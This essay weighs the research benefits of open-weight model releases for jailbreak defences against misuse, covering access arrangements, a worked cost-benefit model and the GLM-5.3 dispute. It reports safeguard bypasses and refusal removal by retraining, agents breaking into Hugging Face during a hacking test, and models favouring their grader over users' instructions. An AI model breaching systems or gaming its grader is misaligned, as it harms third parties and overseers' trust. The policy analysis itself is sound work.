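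Even full employee-level access would not replace open weights for jailbreak research, because these teams assess a company's models and safeguards, and none of the announced projects mainly aims to invent a defence. Goodfire comes closest, since it will analyse activations, and its findings could help OpenAI build better probes. METR's work on monitors could reveal weaknesses in safeguards that OpenAI already uses. Neither arrangement lets an unrelated group try a new form of adversarial training and publish the resulting model.

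Invited access also does not let critics rerun an assessment, because a second team could repeat METR's work only if Anthropic let it in. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who said that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others, but university groups and independent researchers without an invitation still have no access.

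OpenAI also wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is reasonable for jailbreaks in a closed model, which the company can patch, but it would achieve much less with an open model because the developer can't patch copies people have already downloaded.

Embedded teams can see things that people who download weights cannot, including monitoring systems, training data and versions of a model from before its release. OpenAI had already given some testers early versions of its o3 model, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). OpenAI is also paying for Transluce's computing, a cost that often limits university groups to small models. These advantages make embedded access a good way to check a particular company's safeguards, but it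 does not support a research field well.

### Running experiments on someone else's server

A company could let many more people study a model by hosting it and running their experiments on it, an arrangement Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. The simplest step would be to return more than text. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that some measures of a safety classifier's performance require its probability scores, which the interfaces for closed models such as GPT-4 did not provide. With these scores, a researcher can see how well the classifier separates harmful from harmless requests at every threshold, not only the one the company chose.

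Adversarial training and circuit breakers need much deeper access. Two existing services show how a host could provide parts of it. Tinker, from Thinking Machines, lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers with their own data, loss functions and training loops. nnsight, a research tool, lets users submit small computations that read or change a model's activations as it runs. A discussion under *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* compares the two.

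One participant stresses that computations on a model's activations need to run on the same machine as the model. Sending the activations back and forth would be very slow. For each token, OpenAI's larger open model produces 2,880 activations in each of its 36 layers, or 103,680 numbers. At two bytes per number, a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces about 207 MB, and circuit-breaker training compares activations over many such texts.

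But running a stranger's code beside secret weights is a security risk, since the code might try to copy them. nnsight checks that users submit only legitimate operations, while Tinker doesn't accept arbitrary code for the machine that holds the weights. The safer design probably supports fewer defences:

- A defence whose loss depends only on the probabilities of replies, such as ordinary refusal training, would suit a fine-tuning service.
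- CAT also needs gradients for the embeddings, and permission to perturb them during training.
- Circuit breakers and fail-closed alignment need a loss or an intervention that uses the activations inside the model.
- A probe needs the activations, but not the ability to change the weights.

A service could offer all of this for a closed model, but Tinker began with models whose weights were already public. It shows that remote research is technically possible, but it doesn't show that the developers of the strongest closed models would allow it. Replication would also depend on the host keeping old versions running and accepting experiments from its critics. The host could exclude researchers by refusing or suspending their accounts.

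### Releasing weights in stages

Staged release uses limited access as preparation for publishing the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach of this kind and objects to treating openness as a goal in itself. Thinking Machines describes several forms of access that a developer could offer before release:

1. Defenders get early access to the model's outputs, so they can find and patch weaknesses.
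2. Vetted defenders can fine-tune it, for example to build filters.
3. Vetted safety researchers get white-box access.
4. The public gets monitored access, which shows the developer how people try to misuse the model.

The developer can monitor use and revoke access throughout, and publishes the weights only if the evidence supports doing so. Thinking Machines thinks that hosted fine-tuning provides most of the benefits of openness, though it allows more serious misuse than access to outputs alone.

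Vetted researchers with white-box access could do nearly all the defence work covered so far, including training and probing, and could check one another's results. But someone has to choose who gets access, and a developer might prefer established laboratories to students, unknown researchers or persistent critics. Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving a model from one stage to the next, and plans to publish a fuller framework.

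So far, companies have used early access mainly to protect software from a model rather than to make the model harder to jailbreak. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could prepare their defences against its hacking skills. Axios reports that Z.ai similarly gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, and planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls.

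Two weeks is enough to train some defences. Circuit breakers and R2D2 each took less than a day on small models, although a much larger model would need more time or more processors. Critics need longer than that. Zou and colleagues published circuit breakers in 2024, the study of long conversations followed in 2025, and the retraining that revealed the gibberish appeared in 2026. Researchers could work faster with a deadline, but probably not fast enough to do all of that in two weeks.

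The delay also can't protect GLM-5.3 for long. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over the model once its weights were public. Two weeks may still help a security partner find and patch a serious software flaw before attackers get the model.

### Are the existing open models enough?

Weights that are already public will stay public even if every developer stops releasing new ones. Researchers with enough computing power can use them for training, probing and replication without permission. These existing weights are the only substitute that keeps all three kinds of work open to critics.

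Much of the field would hardly be affected if developers stopped releasing new open-weight models. The 2026 papers on WARDEN, AnchorRep and strengthened refusal all tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which Zou and colleagues used for circuit breakers in 2024. Old models take little compute to run and make it easier to compare a new defence with earlier ones. If releases had ended in 2024, these teams could still have done most of their experiments.

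The value of having open models at all is therefore very different from the value of the next release. The first open chat models made a whole field of research possible, but one more may add little to it, particularly if defence researchers keep using Llama 3.

Some failures, however, appear only in newer models. Llama 3 8B was not trained to reason at length before it answers, so it is poorly suited to studying attacks that target the reasoning. *Capability-Routed Guard* showed how unevenly an older defence can work on reasoning models. François and colleagues also identified weak protection for AI agents as a major gap, especially against instructions hidden in material the agents read.

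Agents are changing so quickly that a fixed set of models goes out of date, as the improvement in hacking from gpt-oss-120b to GLM-5.2 suggests. A researcher limited to models from 2025 would have had trouble studying how to stop an agent from being misused for a long attack, because those models would have failed at the attack for other reasons.

Two other recent failures are better arguments for embedded access than for open weights, though neither is a jailbreak. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Publishing the final weights would not have caught it either. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which describes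 joint work by Apollo and OpenAI, reports that models can increasingly favour their grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues. Researchers need versions from different stages of training to see such a trend, and most open releases don't include them.

According to Axios, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in because safeguards stopped leading American models from helping. This was a real benefit of having a recent open model, but it went to people defending computer systems rather than to research on jailbreak defences.

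The reply is therefore right about the long run, but it doesn't show that defence researchers need newer weights today. Open-weight models already include reasoning models and capable agents, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, yet researchers do not seem to have tried R2D2, CAT or circuit breakers on any of them. The main obstacle is probably the cost of compute, which another release would not reduce. Grants for compute, or hosted services that expose the internals of large public models, would do more than new weights to bring these defences up to date.

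## How should the benefit be weighed against the uplift?

Papers on jailbreak defences report how many attacks a defence stops, while studies of misuse report what an altered model can do. Weighing one against the other requires deciding what would have happened if the weights had not been released, which harms and benefits to count, and over how many years. People who agree on the facts can still reach opposite conclusions if they make these choices differently.

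### Marginal effect

The marginal effect of a release is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues built a method for assessing misuse around this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
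3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Of seven earlier studies of misuse checked against these steps, six were incomplete. That does not make them wrong, but the studies covered different steps and made different assumptions, which helps explain why researchers disagreed so sharply about open models.

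Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for models that search software for security flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images that depict real people without their consent. Users could retrain open image generators to depict a specific person and run them on a laptop or phone, and there were few plausible defences.

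The first of those judgements, from February 2024, rested on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. Open models now trail closed ones by only four to seven months on AISI's hacking tests, so that assumption needs checking again, and the estimate of marginal risk may be out of date even if it was right at the time.

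The estimate also depends on the baseline. "Without the release" could mean a world with no such model, one where the same model is available only through an interface, or one where people use the open models that already exist. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a model is safe behind an interface, since safeguards on closed models can fail too.

They acknowledge that their method cannot settle whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks, leaves out the downsides of not releasing, and covers only risks that people have already thought of.

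The benefits of a release can also be compared with what would have happened without it. If an open model repeats information that anyone can find on Wikipedia, that is not a harm of releasing it, and by the same logic, a defence that researchers could have developed just as well on Llama 3 is not a benefit of a model released in 2026. A supporter of openness might be tempted to apply this test only to harms, counting every defence paper that used an open model but only the misuse that would not have happened otherwise, while an opponent might apply it only to benefits.

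### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. They show how the accounting works, not how large the real effects are. The yearly balance is

net benefit = p × r × H − T − M

H is the yearly harm from jailbreaks of closed models, and r is the share of that harm a new defence would prevent. p is how much open weights raise the probability that closed developers deploy such a defence. T is the added harm from attacks that transfer to closed models, and M is the added harm from direct misuse of open models.

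Suppose that H is 100 units and r is 20%, so a successful defence prevents 20 units of harm a year.

| What is judged | p | Expected gain | T | M | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One release | 5% | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | −2.5 |
| One release, when an equally capable model is already public | 5% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| A whole policy of openness | 60% | 12 | 2 | 8 | +2 |
| The same policy, with more misuse | 60% | 12 | 2 | 11 | −1 |

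In the second row, direct misuse adds no harm because attackers already have an equally good model. The harm from transfer remains because a model from another family might produce attacks that work on different targets. This row favors the release because it assumes that researchers learn as much from the new model as they would if no similar one existed. If they could do most of the same work on the older model, p would also fall, and the balance would be negative again if p fell below 2.5%.

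Setting the net benefit to zero gives the chance of success that a release or policy needs:

p = (T + M) / (r × H)

That is 3.5/20, or 17.5%, for the single release in the first row, and 10/20, or 50%, for the policy in the third.

The last two rows differ by only 3 units of misuse. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that does 300 units of harm would account for that difference. Whether the total is positive or negative may therefore depend on the chance of a rare disaster, which nobody can estimate that precisely.

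The +2 for the policy is also an average of two outcomes. There is a 60% chance that the defence arrives and the policy is worth +10 units a year, and a 40% chance that it doesn't and the policy is worth −10 units a year.

### One release or a policy

The policy in the example has a much better chance of producing a defence than any single release does. Eighteen releases that each had an independent 5% chance would together have about a 60% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁸). But if each also added 3.5 units of harm, the total would be 63 units. The example assumes a total of only 10 because many releases resemble a model that is already public.

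The research benefits of successive open-weight models overlap, probably even more than their misuse does, since many defence researchers still work on Llama 3 8B. But more capable models keep enabling attackers to do new things. So the benefits of releasing open weights could have outweighed the harms up to now, even if the next release would do more harm than good.

Judging releases one at a time also lets each developer use the others' releases to justify its own. Suppose a new model would add 3 units of misuse a year, but a rival will publish an equally capable one in three months. The first developer can then argue that its release adds only 0.75 units, because the rest would happen anyway. The rival can make the same argument about the first developer. Both could be right about their own share, but if neither published, the 3 units might not occur.

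A government deciding whether to restrict open weights should consider the combined effect of all the releases its policy would cover. A single developer can't set policy for others, so it can reasonably start with the marginal effect of its own release, provided it counts how that release might encourage others to release their weights.

### Which harms and benefits to count

Direct misuse is irrelevant to whether open weights have made closed models harder to jailbreak, because a person who has removed an open model's safeguards doesn't need a jailbreak. On that question alone, the policy in the example scores +10 instead of +2, and the single release scores +0.5 instead of −2.5.

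The narrow answer is a poor guide to whether anyone is safer, because attackers can switch models. If a new defence blocks 20 units of harm on closed models, but the same attackers then use open models to do 5 of those units anyway, the defence prevents only 15. The policy's expected gain then falls to 9, and its balance to −1.

Weighing all misuse against only the benefit to jailbreak research is also lopsided. Kapoor and colleagues list several other reasons to publish weights, including innovation, competition and more control for users over how a model behaves. They also suggest that open models could reduce the damage from a flaw that might otherwise affect every product built on the same closed model. Tse and colleagues add that people can run open models without sending private data to a company, and adapt them to languages that commercial developers neglect.

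A balance of −2.5 would therefore mean that jailbreak research alone does not justify the release. Deciding whether the developer should keep the weights private would also require estimates of the other benefits, most of which are even harder to compare with misuse than a better defence is.

### Published defences and adopted ones

A published defence protects the users of closed models only if a developer adopts it. Suppose the 60% in the example were the chance that someone publishes an effective defence, and developers adopted one in three of these defences. Then p would be 20%, the expected gain would be 4 units, and the policy's balance would be −6. Developers would have to adopt five in six for the policy to break even.

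Most of the evidence of adoption so far concerns activation probes, and it does not support a rate anywhere near that high. But the number of documented cases is a minimum, and it leaves out refutations that stop a company from relying on a weak defence.

Some adopted defences shouldn't count as a gain, because they only undo harm that openness caused. AnchorRep, for instance, protects models against attacks that someone prepared on another model, usually with that model's gradients. Without public weights, most outsiders could not prepare such attacks. In the example, a defence that stopped every transferred attack and nothing else would prevent 2 units of harm a year, the same amount that transferred attacks caused. Counting the prevented harm but not the original harm would wrongly show a gain of 2 units.

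It's not always clear which attacks belong in this group. People were writing jailbreaks by hand without access to weights, so a defence against those is a real gain. Company researchers, or spies with stolen weights, could have discovered gradient-based attacks in secret. If they had, the open research gave everyone else a warning, which is worth something even though the attack became more common.

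### Timing

Attackers can use a model on the day its weights come out, but a defence developed on it may take years to reach a product. Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that harmful requests could be recognised from the activations of open models, and Google reported in January 2026 that it had put probes into Gemini. That suggests a delay of two to three years, even for a method that needs little compute and is easy to add.

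Delay matters a great deal when the balance is close. Suppose the policy costs 10 units every year from the start, but its expected gain of 12 units a year begins only after three years. After N years, the total is

12(N − 3) − 10N = 2N − 36

The policy's net benefit is negative until year 18. With a delay of one year, it would break even after six years. Few assumptions about AI are likely to hold for 18 years, and companies might develop the same defence themselves before then, which would end the gain.

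The harm from releasing a single model may not last. Once newer open models are clearly better, attackers have little reason to use the old one, so it adds less to misuse. The benefit could last longer than the harm if a company keeps using a defence that researchers developed on the old model.

Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible, which makes mistakes more serious. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, made it excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

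If a few months of testing could reveal whether misuse will cause 8 units of harm or 11, waiting lets the developer use the result to decide whether to publish the weights, which can't be recalled after release. Waiting delays the research, but a few months matter less for work that takes years to reach products.

The estimate is hard to check even after a release. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can easily track where open models spread or what people do with them, which makes it difficult to weigh harms against benefits. The developer of a closed model can at least search its own records for misuse, but for open models T and M may remain guesses.

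### How official reports do the accounting

None of the major reports includes a calculation like the one above, but each involves some of the same choices. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the benefits of openness "may outweigh" the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk the decision-maker will accept. They consider broad benefits, including access for people and countries that cannot afford to train their own models.

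That is a cautious claim. If a model can do little harm, M is close to zero and almost any benefit is enough. The harder case is a model that is both dangerous and useful. Bengio and colleagues do not judge that case, because their report does not recommend policies. They suggest marginal risk as one way to assess a single release, but warn that small increases can add up over many releases.

Tse and colleagues cite the same judgement in their framework, but leave out the condition about models that are not dangerous. The omission is serious because their framework is for frontier models, which are the most likely to fail that condition. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, developed the framework with Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

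The rest of the framework is stricter than that omission suggests. It asks developers to compare a new model with existing ones, and to assess the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could make from it. Because the developer loses control after release, the framework also sets a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones. It then sorts models into three zones:

- Developers may publish the weights of a green-zone model, with basic precautions and documentation.
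- A yellow-zone model calls for a restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers.
- Developers should suspend or postpone the release of a red-zone model.

These zones depend only on risk, so a large benefit to research could not by itself move a model from red to yellow. When a developer chooses between forms of access, however, the framework recommends weighing the added risk against the added benefit. It also calls for periodic reviews of whether risk has built up across releases.

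One of Tse and colleagues' more useful ideas is that how much risk is acceptable depends on how well society can cope. A model that finds software flaws is less dangerous if companies can patch them quickly. The same weights could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable in two years, which is another reason to consider timing. Tse and colleagues leave out the risk of losing control of AI systems because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This makes open release look less harmful in their analysis, and they say they will revisit the choice if the evidence changes.

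The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) instead takes the existence of powerful open models as given and recommends research to make them less harmful. Its priorities include testing what a model can do after hostile retraining, filtering dangerous material from training data, tracing harmful models back to their source and preparing society for misuse that isn't prevented.

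In the example, this means trying to reduce M instead of asking whether the gain exceeds it. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part, and such a group can agree more easily on research priorities than on whether developers should publish weights. Reducing M is worthwhile whichever side is right, but it doesn't help a developer who has to decide about a particular model next month.

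### Openness now, caution later

Some supporters of open models expect the balance to change over time. They start with a strong presumption in favour of openness, because open-source software has driven technical progress for decades and open models have been valuable for research on how neural networks work. But they worry that, in the long run, AI will help people invent new weapons faster than anyone can defend against them, because human bodies will stay about as vulnerable as they are now even if engineers can protect infrastructure.

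On this view, people worry too much about terrorists and too little about hostile governments, which have more resources and could become capable of killing far more people than they can today. Ideally, open models would trail closed ones by a year or two, so that the world could prepare for each new danger. If open models caught up, governments should require a waiting period before developers published weights. Defenders could use the model during this period, which should have a fixed length so that it did not turn into endless bureaucracy.

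In this argument, openness is judged as a policy, all misuse counts, and timing matters a lot. It is more persuasive than a blanket defence of open weights because it includes a condition under which its conclusion would change. That condition has arguably been met, since the best open model is now about three months behind the best closed one on general benchmarks. Anyone who accepts the argument should now support a waiting period for the most capable open models.

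### The dispute over GLM-5.3

The release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which is unusually good at hacking, has led to public debate about these choices. Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to the 320-billion-parameter model for a short period, then published it under a licence that lets people use and alter it freely. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

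According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai presented the release as a challenge to Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai argued that the maintainers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced tools too, not just the organisations that a few companies select. This is a good argument about marginal benefit, because these defenders are the least likely to get early access to a closed model.

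Anthropic replied in September with a report on the model's dangers, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the hacking capabilities available to malicious actors, but accepted that it can also help defenders.

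Fasano and colleagues judge a single release, count its use for cyberattacks, and compare it with some of the best-protected closed models, which makes the difference look large. FAR.AI's testers broke other closed models, such as Grok 4.5, quickly and cheaply, so an attacker without GLM-5.3 would not necessarily have had to use Claude. Another sensible baseline is GLM-5.2, which was already public and whose safeguards had barely interfered with AISI's tests.

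The figures for safeguards are also less important than they look. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, so even a bypass rate of zero would not have protected the public for long. The model's capabilities without safeguards matter more. Fasano and colleagues cite a finding by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. This is better evidence of a marginal effect, because it compares GLM-5.3 with other models that attackers could download, and the testers had no rival product to sell.

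In October, *MIT Technology Review* described a wider dispute (summarised in *Media Monitor*, 2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours more caution. Both have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Those interests are a reason to check their claims carefully, but they don't show that either is wrong.

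Huang is defending a policy and Anthropic's report criticises one release, so the two positions may be compatible. In the worked example, the policy has a balance of +2 even though one release within it has a balance of −2.5. Similarly, a country could encourage open models in general and still ask developers to hold back one that is exceptionally good at hacking.

The most prominent arguments for openness have little to do with jailbreaks. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change told *MIT Technology Review* that the clearest is preventing a mass concentration of power. Someone who gives that argument great weight may support releasing a model even if the release does nothing for jailbreak research.

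Other experts do claim a safety advantage, and compare open models to open-source software. The comparison is only partly convincing. Researchers can find flaws publicly in both, but a programmer can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines, and there is no equally reliable way to fix a jailbreak.

Timing may be the best way to narrow the disagreement. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about five months before its report on GLM-5.3, and says the defenders it selected used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A head start like that is valuable because defenders can patch flaws before attackers have a similar tool. This implies that an open release does less damage once the flaws are patched.

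But the 10,000 flaws include some that defenders would have found with older tools, and finding a flaw does not protect anyone until somebody fixes it. A fair comparison for GLM-5.3 would likewise count only the attacks that people could not have carried out without it and the flaws that small security teams fixed only because they had it. Neither Anthropic nor Z.ai appears to have published either number.
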